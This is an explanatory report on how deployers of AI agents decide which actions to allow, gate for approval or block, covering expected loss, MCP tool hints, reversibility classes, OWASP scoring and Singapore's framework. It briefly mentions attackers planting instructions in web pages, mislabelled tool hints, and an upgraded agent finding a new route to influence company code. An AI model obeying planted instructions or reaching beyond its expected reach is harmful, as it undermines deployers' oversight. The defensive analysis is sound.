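# How deployers of AI agents measure stakes and reversibility: money, third parties, rollback and observability

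## What deployers decide, and the four measures they use

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that works towards a goal over several steps and uses tools to act, for example by sending messages, changing records or moving money. Most definitions share these features, though none is generally accepted, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance for organisations that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies use agents for coding, customer service and routine office work. Each company must decide which actions its agents may take unattended, which need a person's approval, and which are forbidden.

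Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests into three groups to decide what its AI agent could do alone, according to the May 2026 edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The agent resets passwords without an engineer. It diagnoses failed connections between systems, but an engineer must approve any change before the agent makes it. It does not touch production deployments or security settings. These groups make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of requests, respectively. Dayos sorted them by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

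### Agents, deployers and gates

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a refund tool with an order number and an amount, and the surrounding software carries out the request. Each request, including its inputs, is a tool call. The inputs matter as much as the tool because the same refund tool can pay out €40 or €4,000.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, distinguishes an agent's developer, deployer and user. The developer makes the model. The deployer puts the agent to work and chooses its tools, permissions and limits. The user gives the agent its task. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI makes the model, an app company writes the assistant's instructions and invitation template, and a customer asks for a meeting.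 The people who receive the invitations are third parties, affected by the action although they neither deployed the agent nor gave it the task.

A gate is a rule that decides, before a tool call runs, whether to let it proceed, hold it for approval or block it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which deny rules come first and have absolute priority, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person reviews whatever matches neither. The allow rules limit the number of approval requests, because people who see too many start approving them by reflex. A deployer can also let the agent act and check the results later, a pattern that *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists alongside approval in advance. Later review interrupts less work, but it comes too late if the action can't be reversed.

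A gate needs estimates of an action's stakes and reversibility before the action runs. The stakes are how bad the consequences would be if the action turned out to be wrong. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states the principle that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it justifies beforehand.

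### Expected loss

The standard way to express what is at risk is expected loss, the probability of an error multiplied by its cost:

expected loss = *p* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong and *c* is the damage if it is. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, base a gate on *p* × *c* and explain why the probability alone is not enough. A gate based only on the agent's uncertainty would treat a database search and a bank transfer alike if each had a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong search wastes ten cents of computing and a wrong transfer loses €5,000, the expected losses are two cents and €1,000.

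Human review has a cost too, and comparing the two gives a rule for when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it for an agent that can either act or hand the decision to a person. Acting costs *p* × *c* on average, and asking costs a fixed amount of staff time, *h*. The agent should ask whenever *p* × *c* is greater than *h*, or equivalently whenever *p* is greater than *h*/*c*. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. Suppose a review takes €3 of staff time. A possible €40 mistake then deserves one once the chance of error passes 7.5 percent, and a possible €9,000 mistake once it passes one in 3,000. (The rule assumes that the reviewer always gets it right, which flatters human review.)

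Reversibility affects *c*, because an error that someone undoes in time costs less than one that stands. A €9,000 order with a 5 percent chance of being wrong has an expected loss of €450 if nobody can cancel it and the wrong goods are worthless to the buyer. If the supplier allows free cancellation for a day and staff catch nine out of ten wrong orders within that day, the expected loss falls to €45. If nobody notices the errors in time, the expected loss is still €450, even with the right to cancel.

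Zhang and colleagues simulated a gate that chose a safeguard to suit each action. It required a trial run in an isolated environment for some reversible changes, human approval for some irreversible ones, and a second check or no check for other actions. Under that policy, 7.02 percent of simulated 20-step tasks contained a seriously harmful error, compared with 15.53 percent when the gate could only order second checks using the same amount of computing. The researchers assumed how well each safeguard works, so the comparison ranks ways of allocating scrutiny but does not predict harm in a real company.

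### Why nobody can read off either factor

A deployer can't know the true values of *p* and *c* the way a researcher who sets them in a simulation can. The first difficulty is determining *p*.

Benchmark scores can supply an error rate, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an agent behaves the same way from one run to the next. Checking each tool call against written rules also misses many errors, since an agent can follow the refund policy and still refund the wrong order. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a gate that does this kind of checking, and reports on 260 labelled tool calls that changed data. Of the 101 incorrect calls, 42 broke none of the rules, because the rules encoded the company's policy and the mistakes concerned what the user had asked for.

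It is also not enough to ask the model how sure it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and content moderation, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed a decision over. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80 percent, close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, but that average hid individual estimates that ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. All eight models are now well behind the best available, so the gaps are probably a different size in newer models. A deployer would still have to measure them for its own model and tasks.

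The cost *c* is even harder to estimate, since most of it lies in the future and outside the deployer's systems. The harm from a misdirected email, for example, depends on who opens it. Zhang and colleagues treat the true cost as unobserved and have their gate estimate it. Each tool gets a fixed severity score, based on facts such as whether it can change data or transfer value, and the gate scales that score by the number of records, the amount of money and the cost of rolling back. These inputs are all proxies that a computer can look up before the action runs and that someone expects to rise and fall with harm.

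### The four proxies

A measurable quantity that stands in for stakes or reversibility is a proxy. Four of them do most of the work.

- Money at risk, the sum that an action pays out or commits, stands in for the size of the loss.
- The third parties affected stand in for harm that falls outside the deployer's own accounts.
- A rollback path, which is a defined procedure for returning a system to its earlier state, stands in for reversibility.
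- Observability, or how fully and how soon someone able to respond can see what the agent did and what followed, stands in for the chance of catching an error while there is still time to limit it.

The undo window is the time during which an action can still be rolled back, such as the day a customer has to cancel an order. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without restoring the earlier state. For example, a shop can refund a customer for a spoiled birthday cake, but the refund doesn't replace the cake at the party.

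Published advice to deployers relies on some of these proxies more than others. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and its financial impact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula by which an agent hands over to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Both guides use money and reversibility, but neither names third parties or observability. That gap is notable because a company may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake, as Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*.

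### From the 2023 white paper to the three-factor framework

OpenAI's 2023 white paper, by Shavit and colleagues, already combined several of these measures in one example. A user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The price, the closed refund window and the late discovery each contribute to the damage. The paper recommended that a person approve actions too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction. For a wider range of actions, it suggested a lighter method, a ledger that the user can read afterwards. It added that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. It left open the question of how to determine which actions need approval.

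Two years later, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offered a framework for the related question of when a deployer needs automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person while the agent works. The report, written by people from companies, universities and civil society, names three factors: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are high where an agent can reach sensitive personal or financial data, create legal liability through what it writes, or alter critical code, and low where it schedules meetings or summarises text. Financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent communications count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible. Affordances are what an agent's design enables it to do. They are broad for an agent that picks and chains its own tools and remembers earlier sessions,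 and narrow for one that follows a predefined workflow.

Affordances describe the agent, whereas stakes and reversibility depend largely on the action. A €40 refund, for example, costs the same whichever agent issues it. Broad affordances mainly make errors more likely and harder to spot, so they affect *p* more than *c*. IMDA's framework similarly lists reversibility among the factors that affect impact, and autonomy and task complexity among those that affect likelihood.

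### A retailer's agent

To compare the measures, we can use a hypothetical retailer whose customer-service agent can take four actions, each of which might be a mistake.

| Action | Money | Third parties | Way back | How an error might surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Refund €40 to a customer | €40 | The customer | Ask for the money back | A customer who got too much may keep quiet |
| (b) Order €9,000 of stock from a supplier | €9,000 | The supplier | Free cancellation for 24 hours | Someone reads the order confirmation |
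| (c) Email a customer's order history to an address typed in the chat | None | The customer, and whoever owns the address | None once someone has read it | Perhaps only through a complaint |
| (d) Overwrite the delivery notes of 3,000 customers | None directly | 3,000 customers and their couriers | Nightly backup | Deliveries go astray over the following days |

Partnership on AI's examples class all four actions as irreversible, because (a) and (b) are financial transactions, (c) is a communication and (d) overwrites data. Yet the retailer can cancel the order free of charge for a day, and it has a copy of last night's delivery notes. The examples are meant to help decide how much monitoring an agent needs, and they are too coarse for deciding which actions to stop. A €100 spending limit stops the order, which is the most clearly reversible of the four actions, but allows the email, which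 cannot be undone.

Someone therefore has to define what counts as reversible, how much money is a lot, and which outsiders matter. They then have to choose thresholds and check them against outcomes, which is called calibration. There are three views on who should supply the definitions.

Some argue that deployers should start from the same published labels, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a common five-class vocabulary for reversibility. Others think each deployer should write its own definitions, as Dayos did for its IT requests, because the same tool call can be trivial in one business and ruinous in another. A third view leaves the judgment to a model that considers every proposed action in context. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests this approach by instructing a model to involve a human only when an action is materially risky, for instance because it is external,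 costly or hard to reverse.

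## The case for one shared definition

A deployer that labels its own actions has a reason to label them low-risk. It pays for every human review, while customers, suppliers and strangers bear part of the harm from a mistake. If a retailer's agent emails an order history to the wrong address, the retailer may lose nothing. If it counted only its own losses, it would let the agent send such emails without review. Under a shared definition that classifies disclosing data to an outsider as irreversible, the retailer could not label those emails low-risk.

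Shared definitions also make results comparable. Suppose two retailers each report that their agents took no high-risk actions without approval last year. Their reports aren't comparable if one counts refunds above €50 as high-risk and the other counts only those above €5,000. With common categories, a regulator or insurer that oversees fifty retailers could identify the one whose agent emails unfamiliar addresses without supervision and ask that retailer why.

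Small deployers probably have the most to gain from a shared definition. A five-person company has no history of incidents, but it could adopt published labels on its first day, along with a cautious default for any unlabelled tool. It would still choose its own limits. For example, two companies can agree that cancelling a booking costs a known fee but differ over how much an agent may spend on such fees.

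### Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call tools, already has one set of shared labels in use. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a payment company's refund tool, and a client is the agent-side software that calls them. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four optional hints to each tool. The schema reference of the Model Context Protocol (2025) defines these hints and sets their default values.

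| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, and does not only add things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

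A client should therefore assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy data and reach outsiders. Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a client might run a read-only tool straight away but warn the user before running a destructive one.

These defaults protect a small deployer only if its client follows them, and clients vary in how strictly they do, according to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Following them strictly would also produce many approval requests. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found that 1,626 of the tools, or 58.8 percent, had no hints. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 provided hints for every tool and the other 122 provided none. A cautious client would ask for approval before using each tool without hints, even one that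 only looks something up.

The larger problem is that whoever writes a server also writes its hints, and a malicious author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the original design discussion how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The blog post's answer is that a company can base its policy on hints from its own internal servers, while hints from a stranger's server are only information. Guarantees have to come from firm controls such as network restrictions. But a company that runs its own server also writes its own hints, so the protocol doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Removing it would require someone other than the deployer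 and the tool's author to check the hints.

Even a hint given honestly can mean different things in different places. "External" might refer to anything outside the company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. Hints on single tools also miss dangerous combinations. A tool that searches emails is much riskier if the agent can also read web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions, and send messages to outsiders. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints in the July 2026 revision, although a Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals to change the system.

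### Five classes of reversibility

None of the four hints covers whether anyone can undo an action. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a vocabulary that is meant to fill that gap. It has five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act alone | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private file that has a saved earlier version |
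| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | Make a booking that has a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access rights also belong here | Ask every time | Revoke a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Never act alone | Publish a confidential document |

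The class describes what a call does when it works as requested, so it doesn't cover tool malfunctions. If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. Reversibility is separate from severity, since an action that someone can compensate for may still do serious harm first.

R1 is the class that lets an agent change things without asking, and its standard of exact restoration has three requirements:

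1. A version history or a copy made beforehand records the earlier state in full.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might meet the first requirement and neither of the others.

The classifier assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. A call's inputs can lower its class only if they match a narrow form that someone has declared safe. Beginning a database command with SELECT, the usual word for a read, isn't enough, because such a command can trigger functions that do more than read. The classifier returned the expected class in all 738 rule checks. Since the expected answers came from the same rules, this confirms that the software applies the rules consistently but doesn't test whether the rules are right.

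A deployer can change a label to suit its circumstances if it records a reason, but it may never lower the label for disclosure. That restriction is the closest the scheme comes to stopping deployers from calling their own risky actions harmless. A deployer can still use a false assumption to justify a lower label for a payment or a deletion, and the classifier cannot detect the error.

### The registry of 536 tools

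Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, drafting and checking the labels with AI assistance. They placed 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Most of the tools have no outside effect, but more than half of the other 203 are irreversible by this definition.

The researchers translated the existing hints into the five classes to see how much the hints leave out. Read-only tools became R0, and all other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The translated hints differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Every tool the registry placed in R2 differed, because no combination of hints expresses compensation.

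If tools in R2 and above require approval, the hints and the registry lead to different decisions for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would need approval only under the registry, and 41 only under the hints. The overall agreement of about 75 percent also comes largely from easy cases, since 280 of the 363 matches were tools in R0. Among the 178 comparable tools outside R0, the hints and the registry agreed on 83, fewer than half. Ten tools classified as irreversible in the registry carried a read-only hint.

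The comparison can't settle which label is right, because the registry's labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The 51 percent match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi, a coauthor, was the only reviewer and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. No second person rated the same tools independently. At least one AI suggestion was wrong because it overlooked that a browser search tool can write its results to a file. The sample also included every tool in R1 and R2, which make up a third of the sample but only 9 percent of the registry.

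The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the total, though it comes from the same reviewer. In R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched the registry, while in the three classes between them only 17 of 80 did. The review kept only one of the 31 tools that the registry had placed in R1. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found less disagreement on a simpler question. Its annotators disagreed about whether a tool was destructive in 5 of 60 cases, all involving actions they judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. People may find it much easier to agree on what is plainly harmless or plainly irreversible than on the middle classes, where the label matters most for a gate.

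### A shared score for severity

Software security already has a common scale for severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, has built a scoring system for AI agents on top of it. The system starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

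uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, including the agent's autonomy, the reach of its tools, its memory and how hard its decisions are to trace. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 unless the assessor can show that safeguards work, and it never falls below 0.67. R4 similarly requires proof before an unknown tool can get a lower rating.

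In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The weakness has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The ten factors add up to 6.5, which gives an uplift of about 5.0 (7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97) and a final score of 7.1. That moves the weakness from the low band to the high band, which starts at 7. With strong, tested safeguards, the score would be 4.7, or medium. OWASP concludes that in cases like this the deployer should restrict the agent, because fixing the underlying flaw would barely reduce the risk.

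The single number is good for ranking weaknesses but poor for deciding whether an action should go ahead. OWASP warns against averaging scores or reading much into differences within a band, since going from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. All ten of its worked examples, which assume weak safeguards or none, score between 7.1 and 10, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. None of the ten factors measures money or reversibility, so the formula can't directly distinguish a €40 refund from a €4,000 one. OWASP is developing decision trees that would turn its severity bands into decisions for a particular organisation.

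### The retailer's actions under the shared classes

The five reversibility classes do separate the retailer's four actions, which Partnership on AI's examples would all treat as irreversible.

| Action | Class on the known facts | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Refund €40 | R3, because recovery depends on the customer | R2 if the refund is store credit that the retailer can cancel |
| (b) Order €9,000 of stock | R2, because cancellation is free for 24 hours | R3 or R4 if the supplier's terms allow no cancellation |
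| (c) Email an order history to an address typed in the chat | R4, because it discloses data | Nothing, while it remains a disclosure |
| (d) Overwrite 3,000 delivery notes | R3, if a member of staff must restore the backup | R1 if the agent can restore a complete copy before any courier sees the new notes |

The scheme rightly gives the €9,000 order a lower class than the email, whereas a €100 spending limit does the opposite. But the order's class depends on the supplier's terms, which a label attached to a purchasing tool can't include. The class is also open to interpretation, because an order is a message to an outsider and the scheme puts intended disclosures in R4. The order is R2 only if the message is incidental to the purchase, and Waghmare and Sufi accept that the line between intended and incidental disclosures needs clearer guidance.

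Nothing in the standard shows whether the email address belongs to the customer or to a stranger. R4 is the right class for an email to a stranger, but if customers count as outsiders, an email the customer asked for gets R4 too. A customer-service agent that needs approval for every such email can do little on its own. The retailer isn't allowed to lower the class, so it must either pay staff to approve the emails or depart from the suggested policy.

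The retailer has more options with the delivery notes. Last night's backup lacks any changes that customers made today, so it doesn't meet the requirement for a full record. The retailer could instead have its software save the notes immediately before the agent overwrites them. The scheme would then allow it to claim R1 if the software confirms the copy before the call runs and the retailer documents how to restore it. The retailer would also need to be able to restore the notes before any courier's phone downloaded the new ones.

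## The case for definitions set by each deployment

When customers ask a retailer's agent to email them an order history, they usually give an address that the retailer already has on file. The retailer could let the agent send those emails and hold the rest for staff. Whoever writes a published label for email tools can't make that distinction, because they have no access to the retailer's customer accounts.

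The argument for local definitions is that whether an action can be reversed depends on the system it is taken in, and the harm an error does depends on who bears it. The deployer knows more about both than a standards body does, so it should write the definitions. It must also write down its reasons, because nobody can challenge a judgement that a company keeps to itself.

### One call in two databases

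Suppose an agent calls a tool that deletes a patient record. In a software team's test database, the patients are invented and a script rebuilds the data overnight, so at worst the team has to repeat a test. In a hospital's live system, the record may contain the only note that a patient is allergic to penicillin. Staff could restore it from a backup within the hour, but a doctor who opened the patient's file in the meantime may already have prescribed the drug.

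Any single label for deletion is wrong for either the test run or the hospital. If deletion always needs approval, a test run that deletes 400 records needs 400 approvals, which cost €1,200 at €3 of staff time each and prevent almost no harm. If deletion is instead labelled restorable because backups exist, the hospital's agent can delete live records unsupervised.

Under the expected-loss rule, the two thresholds should be far apart. A €3 review is never worthwhile if a mistake in the test database costs €1. If the hospital puts the average harm from a wrong deletion at €60,000, the same review is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds one in 20,000.

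Separate rules create a new risk. The permissive rule is safe only while the agent is connected to the test database. One wrong setting could apply that rule to the live system, where a strict universal label would have stopped the call. A deployer that wants both rules needs a barrier between the two systems, such as login details that work only on the test database.

### What the deployer knows and who bears the cost

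A €9,000 order for the wrong stock could leave a five-person shop unable to pay wages but would hardly affect a supermarket chain. The shop's owner knows how much cash it has, what its supplier's contract allows and whether anyone reads order confirmations at weekends, while an outside body would have to ask.

NIST, the US standards agency, also leaves this judgement to the organisation. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework can help an organisation rank its risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance", defined there as readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives. NIST is revising the framework, but the removals the White House ordered in July 2025, of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, don't concern risk tolerance.

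A hospital can decide how much of its own money to risk, but the patient with the allergy has no say in the threshold for deletions. The point about who bears the loss therefore supports local definitions for the deployer's own losses but counts against them for losses to others.

Deployers can also misjudge their own systems. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, describes an agent that helps the company's staff handle security incidents. His team asked what untrusted content the agent would read, what it could do, how far any damage could spread and whether staff would see its actions. The worst outcome they could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted chat channel.

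In November 2025 the team gave the agent a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any engineer had arrived and asked a second agent, over chat, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the safeguards worked. But the agent had found a new way to influence the company's code with the same tools and permissions. A local assessment depends partly on the model being used, so it should expire when the model changes.

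These weaknesses are the reason to put the judgement in writing, in a calibration record that states a deployment's thresholds, the reasons and evidence for them, who owns them and when they lapse. The hospital's record might require approval for every deletion in the live system because doctors may act on an incomplete file before anyone restores it. It would name the head of medical records as the owner and say that the rule lapses if the hospital changes the model or the backup system. A critic could then dispute a specific claim, such as how long a restore takes. Naming an owner matters because, as Clinton argues, only people with the authority to accept a risk should accept it.

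### Singapore's framework

The Singapore government's guidance centres on local judgement. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced the first version at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. This version lists factors that affect the impact and likelihood of a failure, with examples of each.

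| Affects | Factor | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance for error | Carries out financial transactions | Summarises internal meetings |
| Impact | Sensitive data | Handles customers' personal data | Sees only public information |
| Impact | Reach into external systems | Sends data to other companies' services | Uses only internal or isolated tools |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Can change a database | Can only read it |
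| Impact | Reversibility | Emails people outside the organisation | Schedules meetings |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Chooses every step itself | Follows a set procedure |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy | Extracts action points from a transcript |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external content | Reads the open web | Reads an internal knowledge base |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | Comes from a vendor that discloses little | Built in-house with full visibility |
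| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents hand work to one another | One agent works through a sequence |

The last two factors are new since January. IMDA attaches no weights or cut-off scores to any of the factors. It asks each organisation to limit the risks it has found and then decide whether it can tolerate the risks that remain.

IMDA recommends limits on the agent's tools, its freedom to plan and the damage it can do before someone takes it offline. It prefers limits that software enforces to instructions that the model may not follow. Under that advice, a hospital would give its appointment-booking agent no tool for deleting patient records, rather than instruct it to leave them alone.

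IMDA then asks organisations to decide when a person must approve an action. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones and unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add limits, for example on purchases above a certain sum. The agent should not proceed if the reviewer is unreachable or no policy covers a new action. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments, so even this framework starts from a short shared list. An organisation that copied the list unchanged would have the same problem with routine emails as the retailer.

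Tencent, the Chinese technology company, lets users and organisations adjust the permissions of its coding agent, CodeBuddy, for each project. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but must ask before editing files, running commands or making network requests. A user or organisation can loosen these rules for routine edits to an internal documentation site and tighten them for a project that has access to passwords or live systems. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again even if the user has already approved similar ones. The case shows that a large company can set permissions by project, but IMDA gives no error rates for the looser and stricter settings, so it doesn't show whether Tencent chose the right ones.

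Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, sets a new money limit for each task. Before its payroll agent starts the monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorisation. No general standard could supply that figure, because it depends on who is on the payroll that month.

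To keep local settings sound over time, Version 1.5 also advises organisations to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because very few refusals or very fast answers may mean that people are approving by reflex. It also advises them to define which changes to a system trigger a new review. Anthropic's change of model is a good candidate.

### A precedent from software security

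Security teams had a similar argument about CVSS, the general severity score for software vulnerabilities. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing the score with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees, each a fixed series of questions that leads to a decision. Companies that write software get a different tree from companies that run it because they face different choices.

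Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) published a second version. Deployers using its decision tree assess whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, how exposed the system is, how useful an attack would be to the attacker, and how badly it would affect people and the organisation's mission. These assessments lead to one of four decisions: leave the vulnerability for now, fix it during scheduled maintenance, fix it sooner than usual, or fix it immediately.

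They thought one score was insufficient for several reasons. An organisation can't decide what to do from a severity score alone, and the CVSS standard contained no clear advice on turning scores into decisions. The right decision also depends on the system around the vulnerability, and an aircraft maker has different priorities from a maker of word processors. Scores are also less precise than they look. CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within half a point, but in practice analysts' errors run to 1.5 points or more in either direction, enough to cover the whole medium band from 4.0 to 6.9.

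In one example, an attacker could record an insulin pump's wireless signals and replay them to deliver an unwanted dose. CVSS gives the vulnerability 5.3, a medium score. In a pilot test of SSVC, analysts considered a fictional hospital that gives these pumps to its patients. A severe overdose can kill within hours, so under SSVC's decision tree the hospital should fix the pumps ahead of its normal schedule. Patching in order of CVSS score would put a vulnerability in a company's treasury software, at 8.8, ahead of the pumps, but under SSVC it could wait for scheduled maintenance.

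Defenders of CVSS replied that organisations were misusing it. The published number is usually the base score, which assumes the worst case and ignores the system around the vulnerability. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* urges users to add metrics for current threats and their own environment. Christopher Turner, an adviser to the US National Vulnerability Database, called reliance on the base metrics alone "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*.

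That reply is fair to the standard, but it doesn't explain why so many organisations stop at the base score. One reason is that NVD, the database Turner advises, publishes base metrics and leaves the environmental ones to each organisation. Spring and colleagues add that the US government and the payment-card industry had written base scores into their own patching requirements. Deployers could treat shared labels for agent tools the same way, and many will probably skip local adjustment if it is optional extra work.

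The trees also did not clearly solve the problem of setting priorities. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, SSVC and two other systems on 600 vulnerabilities. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of these vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems, and that both CVSS and SSVC put too many in their high-priority groups. Spring and colleagues described their trees as hypotheses that needed testing before anyone could call them fit for use.

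The precedent also supports definitions that groups of similar organisations share, instead of each company writing its own. SSVC's designers wanted a manageable number of stakeholder groups, each with a decision tree whose decisions members could adjust to their own tolerance for risk. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, built one tree for government bodies and critical infrastructure, and its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* page refers organisations with other missions to other trees. The equivalent for agents might be one set of definitions for hospitals and another for retailers.

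### Self-interest, cost and comparability

The most serious objection is that a deployer that writes its own definitions can write them to suit itself. SSVC limits this by fixing the questions but not the answers. A company can't leave outsiders out of its assessment, because the tree includes a question about harm to them and counts the bankruptcy of third parties as a major impact. Groups should also document the reason for any difference between their trees, with public evidence where possible. Documentation makes self-serving choices easier to see, but it restrains them only if someone with no stake in the answer reads it and can check it.

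The analysis is a problem mainly for small firms, which may have nobody to do it. Much of the work is reusable, since once a company has established which systems it can't do without, it only needs to update the answer occasionally. Where a deployer lacks information, Spring and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions, such as treating a system as open to the internet if nobody knows how exposed it is. They also advise keeping decision trees small. A tree with four possible decisions is probably too big once it has more than 60 combinations of answers, and an early version of their own had 225. For a five-person company with an agent, however, cautious assumptions mean many approval requests, so the work shifts from doing the analysis to reviewing requests.

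The third objection is that regulators and insurers can't compare companies that define risk differently. Supporters of local definitions answer that companies can share a vocabulary and still set their own thresholds. Two retailers could both report how many emails their agents sent to addresses not on file, even if one allows none without approval and the other allows a few. CERT/CC, which maintains SSVC, now takes a similar position on CVSS. SSVC's designers first offered its decision trees as possible replacements for the CVSS score, but CERT/CC describes the two systems as complementary and wants to use components of CVSS as inputs to SSVC decisions.

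A shared vocabulary helps only if people apply it consistently. In the SSVC pilot, six analysts rated nine vulnerabilities, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.81 on whether attackers were exploiting a vulnerability, but only 0.15 on its effect on the organisation's mission and 0.12 on its effect on safety. Five of the six analysts had helped write the scheme, which probably raised the figures. The safety and mission questions had more possible answers than the others, which makes agreement harder. The researchers later revised the definitions but did not repeat the test. General scores can also be applied inconsistently. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users whose ratings differed from one another's and from their own earlier ones.

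Part of the disagreement over safety probably came from missing facts. The description of the fictional hospital left out how closely staff monitored patients with insulin pumps, and that detail could move the rating from hazardous to catastrophic. Staff at a real hospital would know it, but an outsider comparing two hospitals' ratings would need each hospital to record it next to the rating.

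## The case for letting a model judge each action

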